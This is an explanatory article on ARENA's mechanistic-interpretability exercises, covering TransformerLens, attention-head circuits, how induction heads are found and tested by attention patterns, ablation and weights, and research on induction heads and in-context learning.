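# ARENA's exercises on TransformerLens and induction circuits

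## The exercise set and the background it assumes

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a machine-learning bootcamp for people who want to do technical work on AI safety. It lasts four to five weeks and takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several safety organisations share. ARENA scheduled its ninth run for October 5 to November 6, 2026. Participants spend most of the early days working in pairs through structured programming exercises, which are also free online for anyone working alone.

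Callum McDougall founded the programme, and other staff have since added to the materials. ARENA's report on its eighth run credits David Quarel with new reinforcement-learning exercises and James Hindmarch with new ones on AI control. Set 1.2, "Intro to Mech Interp", belongs to the chapter on transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network runs by examining its weights and internal activity. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026), an account of working through the course alone, lists 1.2 straight after 1.1, where learners build a transformer from scratch. Learners therefore start 1.2 having written the matrix multiplications themselves, and go on to study what a trained model does with them.

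*Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, an independent study guide to the course from arena-in-12-weeks, describes the notebook's four parts. In the first, learners load GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, with a library called TransformerLens and inspect its tokens, settings and internal values. In the second, they find the induction heads, the components that continue repeated text, in a two-layer practice model. The third introduces hooks, which let learners change internal values while the model runs. In the fourth, they reverse-engineer the induction circuit from the weights. The guide treats the first two parts as the core session and the other two as a next step.

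### From tokens to predictions

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The models here have a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Spaces affect how text is split into tokens, so the name "Ralph" may be one token with a space in front of it and two tokens ("R", "alph") without.

At every position, the model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. For example, TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* gives GPT-2 Small a sentence about John and Mary that ends "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model assigns " Mary" a logit of 18.09 and " the" a logit of 15.38. The gap of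 2.71 makes " Mary" about e^2.71, or 15, times as likely as " the", with probabilities of 70% and just under 5%.

Loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, usually averaged over positions. If the next token is " Mary" and the model gave it a probability of 0.70, the loss at that position is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If the model spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the loss would be about 10.8.

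The residual stream is a vector at each token position that links the tokens to the logits. It starts as the token's embedding, a row of the embedding matrix W_E. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, and the unembedding matrix W_U converts the final total into logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Anthropic, describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. What one layer adds stays there for later layers unless some component removes it. A vector of several hundred numbers can also carry many messages at once, because different components can use different directions.

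With no layers between the embedding and unembedding, the model would reduce to W_E W_U and could at best learn which token tends to follow which. It would need attention heads to use earlier tokens. The direct path remains in bigger models and handles patterns between adjacent tokens. *See the circuit, then prove it*, another independent lesson on the notebook, gives the example of boosting "York" after "New".

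### Where a head reads and what it copies

An attention head moves information from earlier positions, the sources, to a later one, the destination. In the TransformerLens convention each residual vector is a row, and weight matrices multiply it on the right. With X as the stack of residual vectors, one row per position, a head computes:

```
Q = X W_Q        K = X W_K        V = X W_V
A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d_head + M)
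output = A V W_O
```

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_head is their length. M is the causal mask, which sets the score of every future position to minus infinity so that its attention weight is zero. A is the attention pattern. Row i of A shows how much destination i reads from each source, and each row sums to one.

Substituting the first line into the other two leaves the four weight matrices in only two combinations:

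```
W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ        (where the head attends)
W_OV = W_V W_O         (what it copies from there)
```

An attention head can be split into a QK circuit and an OV circuit. The QK circuit gives destination i and source j the score x_i W_QK x_jᵀ, before scaling and softmax. The OV circuit maps the source's vector x_j to x_j W_OV, which is added at the destination, weighted by the attention j received. The main point of the algebra is that these two jobs are separate. If two destinations attend equally to the same source, the head sends both the same vector from that source, whatever the reason for the attention. This form is meant for analysis, since running a model with the large multiplied-out matrices would waste computation.

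Heads in the same layer also work independently, and their outputs are added together, so it makes sense to describe what a single head does. Textbooks usually describe a layer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by one large output matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show is equivalent.

The paper's formulas differ from the notebook's because Anthropic's notation treats residual vectors as columns and multiplies on the left, which gives W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. After allowing for the transposed weights, the QK product is the same matrix in both conventions, and the OV product in one is the transpose of the OV product in the other. The terminology differs too. The paper often uses "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" for longer products that include the embedding and unembedding and so run from tokens to tokens, which TransformerLens users call the full circuits.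 A full OV circuit, W_E W_OV W_U, has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000.

### One pass through "Harry Potter … Harry"

arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box*, an earlier version of the same study guide, uses the text "Harry Potter went to class. Harry". A model that has never met the name should still be able to predict "Potter", because the answer is in the prompt. Treat each word and the full stop as one token, and put the special beginning-of-sequence token at position 0. The first "Harry" is then at position 1, "Potter" at 2, and the final "Harry" at 7.

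In layer 0, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2, it reads "Harry" from position 1 and writes a vector to the residual stream whose direction encodes that the previous token was "Harry". At position 3, the vector encodes that the previous token was "Potter", and so on through the text.

In layer 1, the induction head at position 7 forms its query from the current token, "Harry", and its keys from the labels. The best match is position 2, whose label is "Harry", so the head attends there. Its OV circuit copies the token there, "Potter", into the stream at position 7 in a form that raises the logit for "Potter".

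The head's keys come from the labels, so "Harry" matches one position to the right of its earlier occurrence, at the token that needs copying. If the keys came from the tokens themselves, "Harry" would match position 1 and the head would copy "Harry". K-composition is when a later head builds its keys from an earlier head's output in this way.

A single layer cannot do this, because all its heads read the same stream and none can use a label that another head in that layer writes. Before layer 0, the stream at position 2 contains only "Potter" and no information about the preceding "Harry".

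One-layer models do have a partial substitute for the induction circuit. Elhage and colleagues show that a one-layer attention-only model amounts to next-token statistics plus "skip-trigrams", which are patterns of the form A … B → C, where a head at B attends back to A and raises the probability of C. Such a model could get this example right, having learned from its training data that an earlier "Potter" makes "Potter" likely after "Harry". It would fail on a pair of names that never appeared together in that data. Skip-trigrams also produce characteristic errors, because where a head attends is determined separately from what it copies. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay". The induction circuit doesn't rely on learned pairs, so it works even on random tokens, which is why the exercises use repeated random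 sequences to find it.

### TransformerLens

An ordinary run of a model in PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks, returns the logits and discards the intermediate values, which TransformerLens keeps. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, first called EasyTransformer, because Nanda found very little open-source software for looking inside models after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, according to the library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. Its core features follow Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. Nanda wanted to make the gap between an idea for an experiment and its result as short as possible. The demo recommends McDougall's tutorial for a gentler start.

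In the TransformerLens versions that ARENA's notebook was written for, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")` loads GPT-2 Small. `run_with_cache` runs the model on a text and returns the logits and an activation cache, which is a dictionary of intermediate values. `cache["pattern", 0]` holds the attention patterns of layer 0 as an array with the axes batch, head, destination and source. For one text, its shape is [1, 12, n, n], where n is the number of positions.

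Many beginners get that n wrong. "The cat sat on the mat" has six tokens, but its attention patterns are 7 × 7 because TransformerLens puts a beginning-of-sequence token in front by default. This moves every absolute position up by one. In the seven-token Harry Potter text, the final "Harry" is therefore at row 7, counting from zero, and row 6 is the full stop. Relative distances do not change, so "Potter" is still five places back from the last "Harry". The extra token can be useful because a row of attention must sum to one even when a head has nothing to match, and heads often put the surplus on the first position. GPT-2's training did not include the token in this role, but according to TransformerLens' demo, adding it often makes the model's behaviour more stable.

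TransformerLens also lets users change activations during a run. It places a named hook point around every activation, and a hook is a function that the library calls at that point. The function receives the current value and can return a replacement, which the rest of the model then uses. PyTorch's own hooks act on whole layers, whereas these reach individual steps inside a layer. `run_with_hooks` attaches hooks for a single run and removes them afterwards. If the code crashes during the run, a hook may stay attached and distort every later result until the user calls `reset_hooks`.

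The most common use is ablation, which means removing a component's output, for example by setting it to zero, to see what depends on it. TransformerLens' main demo zeroes the values of one head in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small on a single sentence, and the loss rises from 3.999 to 5.453. (The accompanying text calls it head 7, but the code removes head 8.) The increase shows that the model relied on that head for that sentence, but not what the head was doing. arena-in-12-weeks also warns that zeroing is crude, since the rest of the model may never receive a vector of zeros in normal use.

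Axis order can also cause mistakes. The head is the third axis at the hook point for a head's output before W_O, but the second axis at the hook point for the attention pattern. Code that zeroes index 0 of the third axis removes head 0 when applied to the output, but when applied to the attention pattern it zeroes the first destination row of every head without raising an error.

The library used in the exercises has changed considerably. Larson (2026) announced version 3.0 in *TransformerLens 3.0* on April 17, 2026, after becoming primary maintainer in February. Earlier versions reimplemented each supported model in a common design, so support for new models lagged. Version 3.0 instead wraps the original HuggingFace code (HuggingFace hosts most openly available models) in a layer called TransformerBridge, and it supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. `HookedTransformer` still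 works throughout the 3.x versions, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* lists it as deprecated and due for removal in the next major version.

The differences for a learner are small so far. The TransformerLens migration guide lists `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` as unchanged, and old hook names still work as aliases. The change most likely to cause confusion is that the bridge doesn't simplify the model's weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. `HookedTransformer` simplified them on loading, for instance by folding part of the normalisation step into neighbouring matrices, so an old analysis of GPT-2 may give different numbers on the bridge without that call.

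### The practice model

GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and many other components. For the search, the notebook switches to a model with two layers of 12 heads, a residual stream 768 numbers wide and heads of size 64. arena-in-12-weeks gives the full configuration, which closely follows the small models in the 2021 Anthropic paper. The model's designers deliberately left out or altered several standard parts.

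The model has no MLPs, the blocks of neurons that normally follow each attention layer. MLPs apply a non-linear function, so their effect does not split into separate terms, and Elhage and colleagues say they have had much less success understanding them. Without MLPs, everything in the residual stream is either the token's embedding or the output of a head.

The practice model also has no layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales each residual vector before a layer reads it, by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so one component's effect on the logits depends a little on all the others. Anthropic's own small models kept it, and the researchers had to work around it in the mathematics. In the practice model, with the attention patterns held fixed, the logits are exactly a sum over 169 paths, apart from constant terms: one straight from embedding to unembedding, 24 through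 a single head, and 144 through a layer-0 head followed by a layer-1 head.

Two layers is the smallest depth at which one head can use another's output. With only two, any composition must run from layer 0 to layer 1, and the model's 24 heads are few enough to look at one by one.

A standard GPT-2 model adds a position vector to the residual stream at the start, where any component can read it and pass it on. The practice model adds position vectors only to the inputs of the queries and keys, a scheme labelled "shortformer" in TransformerLens. Heads can still attend by position, as the previous-token head must, but the values contain no position vectors, so heads cannot copy these vectors between tokens.

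This rules out another way of doing induction. A layer-0 head at the second "Harry" could find the first one and copy its position, and a layer-1 head could then add one to that position and attend there. The output would be the same, but the heads would compose through queries instead of keys. Without this alternative, a learner who finds an induction head in the practice model has good reason to expect that it relies on a previous-token head. arena-in-12-weeks adds that induction heads form two to three times earlier in training under this scheme, but doesn't give the measurement.

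These simplifications make the practice model less like real models. It has no MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so even a complete account of its 24 heads would leave most of what GPT-2 contains unexplained.

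## Finding induction heads from attention patterns

The notebook makes it easier to spot induction heads by eye among the practice model's 24 attention patterns. It runs the model on a text for which an induction head's pattern shows a recognisable stripe.

### The repeated-token test

The text is a block of random tokens, for example 50, followed by an exact copy of itself. The code draws the tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, so the model cannot have memorised the sequence in training. In the first copy, earlier tokens don't help predict the next one, so the lowest possible expected loss is about 10.8 per token, which comes from assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary. A trained model usually does worse because it gives most of its probability to tokens that would continue ordinary text.

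The loss drops sharply on the second copy, and according to arena-in-12-weeks, GPT-2 predicts the repeated gibberish with near-perfect accuracy. The drop begins at the copy's second token, because the repeat can't be detected until its first token has appeared.

The drop in loss shows that the model uses information from the prompt, but not how. A model that only raised the probability of every token already in the text would also improve. If it spread its probability evenly over the 50 tokens in the block, its loss would be ln 50, or about 3.9, without using their order. A loss well below 3.9 means that the model does use the order, but it could do so in more than one way. For example, some models could copy positions between tokens, though the practice model's design rules this out. Learners have to look inside the model to find the mechanism.

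### Four kinds of head

Learners sort heads into four types by which cells in their attention patterns have high attention. The last column of the table uses the sequence A B C A B C, with positions numbered from 0 and no beginning-of-sequence token. It shows where each type of head would read from when the destination is the second B, at position 4.

| Head type | Bright cells | Source for the second B |
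|---|---|---|
| Current-token | source = destination (the main diagonal) | 4, the same B |
| Previous-token | source = destination − 1 (a stripe just left of the diagonal) | 3, the second A |
| First-token | source = 0 (the first column) | 0, the first A |
| Induction | source = destination − (N − 1), in the second copy only | 2, the first C |

N is the length of the block. The first copy occupies positions 0 to N − 1 and the second N to 2N − 1. A token at destination d in the second copy also appeared N places earlier, at d − N. An induction head should attend to the token that came next, one place to the right:

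```
source = (d − N) + 1 = d − (N − 1)
```

In A B C A B C, N is 3 and the offset is 2. The second A, at position 3, should attend to position 1, which holds B, and the second B should attend to position 2, which holds C. The second C, at position 5, should attend to the second A, at position 3, because that A followed the first C. The beginning-of-sequence token does not affect the offset.

### The induction score

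The induction score turns the stripe into a number. It is the average attention on the expected cells over all destinations in the second copy:

```
score = (1/N) × Σ A[d, d − (N − 1)],   for d = N, …, 2N − 1
```

A head that puts all its attention on those cells scores 1. Ordinary heads score close to zero. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a study of eight small open models, puts the chance level at about 0.011. Researchers also call this the prefix-matching score, and their versions differ slightly. For example, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) drops the final destination, which has no next token to predict, and averages the other N − 1 cells.

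The notebook reportedly averages the whole diagonal containing the stripe, which makes the score a little too low. With N = 50 and a beginning-of-sequence token, the text has 101 positions and the diagonal has 101 − 49 = 52 cells. Fifty belong to the second copy, and the other two belong to the last two tokens of the first copy, which have nothing to match. If a perfect induction head puts no attention on those two cells, it scores 50/52, or about 0.96. The shortfall may be smaller in practice, because one of the two cells is for attention to the beginning-of-sequence token, where heads often put surplus attention. arena-in-12-weeks says this doesn't change the ranking of heads.

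In the practice model, heads 1.4 and 1.10 (heads 4 and 10 in layer 1, counting from zero) usually have strong induction scores, and 0.7 is a prominent previous-token head. This fits the two-layer circuit, in which the previous-token head is in the earlier layer. arena-in-12-weeks suggests repeating the search with new random blocks, other block lengths and a shuffled second half. Changing the block length controls for heads that always attend 49 positions back, regardless of the tokens. Such a head would score close to 1 with blocks of 50 tokens but low with blocks of 20. Shuffling the second half should weaken a genuine induction pattern.

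These labels describe what a head does on a particular kind of text. On ordinary prose, head 1.4 can look like a first-token head, presumably because prose contains fewer matches. A learner who had plotted attention patterns only for prose could easily have misclassified it.

### The 2022 paper

The induction score measures only where a head attends, which is half of the definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., Anthropic, 2022). The paper requires two properties on repeated random tokens. The first is prefix matching, meaning the head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token or of the last few tokens. The second is copying, meaning the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. A head can have one property without the other. In the paper's models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well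 but lowered the logit of the attended token, so they did not count as induction heads.

The paper's larger claim is that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. A bigger difference means the model gains more from the extra context.

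*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* followed 34 models through training, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In models with at least two layers, the difference between the loss at position 50 and the loss at position 500 jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the training loss has a bump there. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-layer circuit, had neither the jump nor the heads.

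Changes in individual predictions fit this account too. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursley", which they split into several tokens. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, and copying what came next last time would produce "Dursley" again.

Two things can appear together without one causing the other, and the researchers discuss this problem at length. Training may have reached a point at which models could combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once. The large models had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, so their timing is less precise. All the models trained on a given dataset saw the same texts in the same order, so the 34 models are not fully independent.

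To get closer to a causal test, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction no longer needed two layers. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes a position's key with the key before it:

```
new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)
```

Each head learns its own s, a number between 0 and 1. The key at "Potter" can then carry information about the "Harry" before it without a previous-token head. If induction drives the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models should now show the jump, and they did. In two-layer models, it came earlier than usual. This is good evidence that being able to do induction is enough to produce the jump in small models, though larger models may also have other mechanisms.

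The researchers' strongest evidence comes from ablation. When they removed heads one at a time from small attention-only models, they found that almost all the in-context learning depended on the induction heads. Ablations also showed that induction heads contribute in small models with MLPs, but the researchers considered this evidence only suggestive about whether the heads account for most of the effect, because an MLP can combine the outputs of several heads. They did no ablations on the large models, which would have required a lot of compute. For those models, the claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning rests on correlation and on analogy with small models.

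One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching next word across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another, given lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. Both also scored highly for prefix matching on random tokens. It is therefore plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but a few chosen examples cannot show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way.

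Exact matching only partly describes an induction head, even in two-layer models. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described replacing heads' attention with idealised versions and measuring how much of their benefit remained. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the previous-token head's effect on the loss. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the head's benefit unexplained by these rules.

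### Why the heads appear suddenly

The 2022 paper reported the jump but did not explain why it was so abrupt. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this in two-layer attention-only models trained on a small artificial task. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a repeat of one character, whose label the model had to give. Labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to use the context. Accuracy stalled at about 50%, with the model guessing between the two labels, and then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

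The researchers used a method they call clamping: they fixed part of the computation at its ideal value throughout training and watched the model learn the rest. They identified three parts that have to develop together:

- The first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- The induction head matches its query to the right key.
- The induction head copies the attended label to the output.

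Each part improved smoothly when the other two were already in place. Learning all three at once produced the plateau and the sudden drop in loss.

A simple mathematical model shows why. Suppose a network has to learn three vectors a, b and c whose products match some target. The loss is ½ Σ (target_ijk − a_i b_j c_k)², and the gradient for a contains b and c as factors. While b and c are small, a barely changes, and the same holds for the other two. Once all three have grown a little, each speeds up the others. Similarly, a previous-token head is of little use for induction until a later head can use its output. Singh and colleagues also found that adding character classes slowed the matching part, while adding labels slowed the copying part, so the same delay in the jump can have different causes.

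Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked at the timing in models trained on ordinary text. For a batch of B sequences with C tokens each, they found that induction heads begin to form after about

```
tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38
```

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this comes to about 46 million tokens. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed points, and model size made no significant difference. When the batch size doubles, the heads appear after about 23% fewer training updates but 55% more tokens.

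The content of the training text affected how strong the heads became more than when they formed. Models developed stronger induction heads when more of their training text contained repeated pairs of tokens. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, because short stretches of natural text contain few repeats worth copying. The architecture is probably not the obstacle, since Tom Lieberum reported in another comment on the 2022 paper that models easily learned induction from artificial data with a context of only four tokens.

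The models in the study by Singh and colleagues developed several induction heads whose effects added up. Keeping only the strongest head in the second layer gave about 98% accuracy, and so did removing that head and keeping the rest. Removing any other single head made almost no difference. A learner who ablates one induction head and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

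All eight models in *Reading Without a Reader* had a head with an induction score between 0.869 and 0.978. Removing the top head harmed copying clearly more than removing random heads in OPT-125M and two of the Pythia models, but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 family. This may be because other heads took over. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head.

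### Induction beyond exact tokens

Random tokens remove the effect of memorised phrases, but they also remove meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) reports a second type of induction head, the concept induction head, which the standard test is poorly suited to detect. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even when it spans several tokens. Concept heads tend to attend to the word's last token. If the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", a token head attends to "window" and a concept head to "ane".

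To find the concept heads, the researchers took each head's output from a text where a multi-token word was about to repeat and inserted it into a text without the earlier copy. They then measured whether this raised the probability of the word's second token, which is two positions ahead. A head that raises it probably carries information about more than the next token.

Ablation separated token heads from concept heads. In Llama-2-7B, removing token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation largely intact. Removing concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not verbatim copying. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word. After a similar ablation, Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The split was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The notebook's score is still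 a sound way to find heads that copy literally, but it would miss many of the heads Feucht and colleagues found most important for translation.

In natural text, "New" may be followed by "York" in one sentence and "Jersey" in the next, so matching the current token alone does not determine which continuation to copy. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes induction heads whose attention adapts to the wider context. On artificial sequences built to require this, removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so the drop is unlikely to come from the general damage of removing heads.

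### Induction heads and few-shot learning

Many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where a prompt contains several worked examples and the model has to apply the same rule to a new case. The 2022 paper mostly measured the loss difference between early and late tokens instead. Later ablations suggest that different heads matter for few-shot learning than for this loss difference.

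The alternative candidates are function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. To score a head, researchers average its output over prompts with correct examples. They then run the model on prompts with shuffled example answers, replace the head's output with that average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that several high-scoring heads attended to the example answers, as induction heads might, but showed no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

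Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing the top induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy, but some of those heads were also strong function-vector heads, because the two scores are correlated. When the researchers spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads did in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. On the loss difference used in 2022, however, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size.

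This is strong evidence that induction heads are not the main direct cause of few-shot learning in larger models. Induction may still contribute, because the experiment spared the heads that score highly on both measures and so did not measure their contribution. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may also help models develop function-vector heads, which use a more complex mechanism. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, and many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. However, Yin and Steinhardt did not test this idea by blocking induction heads during training.

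Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in three models with a reference size of 3 billion parameters. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance, and induction heads mattered more for the loss difference. One model was a standard transformer. The second started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers during training, and the third ran one block of layers twice. When the researchers removed larger shares of heads, the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the standard one did, on both measures. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. A model's reliance on induction heads therefore depends on how its developers built it as well as on its size.

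## Testing the circuit by attribution, ablation and weights

A clean induction stripe shows only where a head attends. Learners use attribution and ablation to check whether the head's output affects the prediction, and they examine the weights to check whether the head finds its target by K-composition.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

Direct logit attribution splits the logit of one token into the contributions of separate components. The unembedding is linear, so a learner can multiply each component's output by W_U separately and add the results. In the practice model this gives 25 terms, one for the direct path and one for each of the 24 heads:

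```
logit(t) = x₀ · u_t + Σ r_h · u_t      (sum over the 24 heads h)
```

Here x₀ is the current token's embedding, r_h is the vector that head h writes at the current position, and u_t is the column of W_U for token t. The sum is exact apart from constant bias terms. It groups the 169 paths described earlier, so each layer-1 head's term includes the direct path from the embedding to that head and the 12 paths that reach it through layer-0 heads.

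In "Harry Potter went to class. Harry", a learner would take the outputs at position 7 (the final "Harry") and the unembedding column for "Potter". An induction head should have one of the largest terms. A large term can still be unimportant, because adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A safer measure is how much a head raises the logit for "Potter" relative to the average token's logit or that of a plausible alternative.

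The previous-token head will probably score low, although the circuit needs it. The attribution counts only what the head writes at position 7, where it records that the previous token was a full stop. That information doesn't help predict "Potter". The head writes the useful label at position 2, and this label affects the prediction through the induction head's attention pattern, which the attribution treats as fixed. *See the circuit, then prove it* warns that a component with a low score can still matter through later heads.

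Gradient-based attribution can miss the same thing. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change to the key there hardly changes the softmax. The gradient is then close to zero, so the token before the attended one gets little attribution.

### Removing heads

Ablation captures a head's indirect effects because the rest of the model runs again without that head. arena-in-12-weeks recommends comparing the loss on the second copy of the random tokens in three cases: with the model untouched, with the candidate head removed, and with a low-induction-score head removed. The third case is a control, since removing almost any head may do some damage. Removing a good candidate raises the loss clearly more than removing the control head does.

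Removing head 0.7 further tests whether heads 1.4 and 1.10 build their keys from its output. If they do, their induction stripes should fade even though the hook changes nothing directly in layer 1. Removing 1.4 and 1.10 together as well as separately also makes sense, because one induction head can compensate for the loss of another.

The main objection to zero ablation is that zero is an unnatural value. Suppose a head writes nearly the same vector on every text, plus a small part that depends on the text. Later weights have adapted to the constant part, so zeroing the whole output can make the head look more important to the task than it is. Replacing the output with its average over many texts keeps the constant part, but the average may also be a vector the head never produces.

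Another option is resampling, which replaces the head's output with its output on a different text. The head does produce such vectors, but they carry information about the wrong text, so a resampled induction head may raise the logit of a wrong token. The measured effect therefore depends on the replacement, and comparing the head with a control head under the same replacement is more informative than the size of the increase alone.

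### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Attribution and ablation describe what the model does on the texts a learner tries. The weights allow checks across the whole vocabulary.

The simplest check is whether the induction head copies. Its full OV circuit, W_E W_OV W_U, has a row for each source token and a column for each output token. Each entry is the amount the head adds to the output token's logit when it attends only to the source token. If the head copies, the diagonal entry should be the largest in most rows. When two induction heads attend to the same place, their outputs add, so a learner can also test the sum of their OV circuits.

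The next check is whether the layer-0 head picks the previous position. The practice model adds a position vector p to the inputs of the queries and keys, so the score splits into four parts:

```
(x_i + p_i) W_QK (x_j + p_j)ᵀ
   = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ + x_i W_QK p_jᵀ + p_i W_QK x_jᵀ + p_i W_QK p_jᵀ
```

The last part depends only on the two positions. After masking and softmax, a table of its values should show a stripe just left of the diagonal.

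One fixed matrix can select the previous position from every position if the position vectors behave like waves. Suppose position n has the coordinates (cos ωn, sin ωn). Moving back one position is then a rotation by the angle ω, wherever you start. If W_QK applies that rotation to the query at position i, its product with the key at position j is cos(ω(i − 1 − j)), which is highest at j = i − 1. Using several frequencies makes the peak sharper. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread includes exercises, written to accompany the 2021 paper, in which readers write out such matrices by hand.

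The last check joins the two heads. The label at a source position is the previous token's embedding multiplied by the OV circuit of head 0.7. The induction head compares that label with the current token, which gives the table

```
W_E W_QK(1.4) W_OV(0.7)ᵀ W_Eᵀ
```

Rows stand for the current token and columns for the token before the source. If the entry in row "Harry", column "Harry" is the largest in its row, then when the current token is "Harry", this path gives the highest attention score to sources that follow "Harry". A strong diagonal across the vocabulary means the weights can do induction for arbitrary tokens. The table leaves out the other 11 layer-0 heads, so it can't show how much of the real attention score comes from this path.

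### Why the products stay factored

The vocabulary has 50,278 tokens, so each of these token-by-token tables would take up 10 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. Its rank is at most 64, because the head passes all the information through vectors of 64 numbers. TransformerLens can therefore store the table as a product AB, where A is 50,278 × 64 and B is 64 × 50,278. The two factors hold 6.4 million numbers, about 390 times fewer than the table.

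Many calculations don't require the full table. A learner can compute a few rows at a time to check whether each row's largest entry is on the diagonal. AB also has the same non-zero eigenvalues as BA, so they can be computed from BA, which is only 64 × 64.

### Measuring composition

The practice model has 144 pairs of a layer-0 head and a layer-1 head, and each pair could compose through queries, keys or values. The composition score helps to find the pairs worth examining:

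```
score(A, B) = ‖AB‖ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)
```

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A is the earlier head's W_OV. B is the later head's W_QK for Q-composition, the transpose of W_QK for K-composition, and W_OV for V-composition.

Three small matrices of rank one show how it works:

```
A = [0 1]      B = [0 0]      C = [1 0]
    [0 0]          [1 0]          [0 0]
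```

A reads the first coordinate of a row vector and writes to the second. B reads the second coordinate, so it reads everything A writes. AB has a single entry of 1, and the score is 1. C reads only the first coordinate, so AC and the score are both zero.

Scores for real heads are much lower than 1. If two matrices of rank 64 act with equal strength in all 64 directions, and the second reads exactly what the first writes, their score is only 1/8. Random pairs score above zero because the second matrix reads a little of whatever the first writes. In a residual stream 768 numbers wide, a random pair scores about 1/√768, or 0.036, so a score of 0.1 would be high.

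Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape. Most head pairs in their two-layer model scored well below that average, which suggests that these heads mostly use separate parts of the residual stream. The score shows only that one head reads what another writes, so a learner still needs the matching table to find out what information passes between them.

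In the practice model, K-composition between head 0.7 and the induction heads should stand out. Heads in this model cannot copy position vectors, which blocks the usual Q-composition route, but there may be a way around this. Neel Nanda notes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that models with relative position schemes could in theory derive absolute positions from the causal mask.

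### What the 2021 paper found

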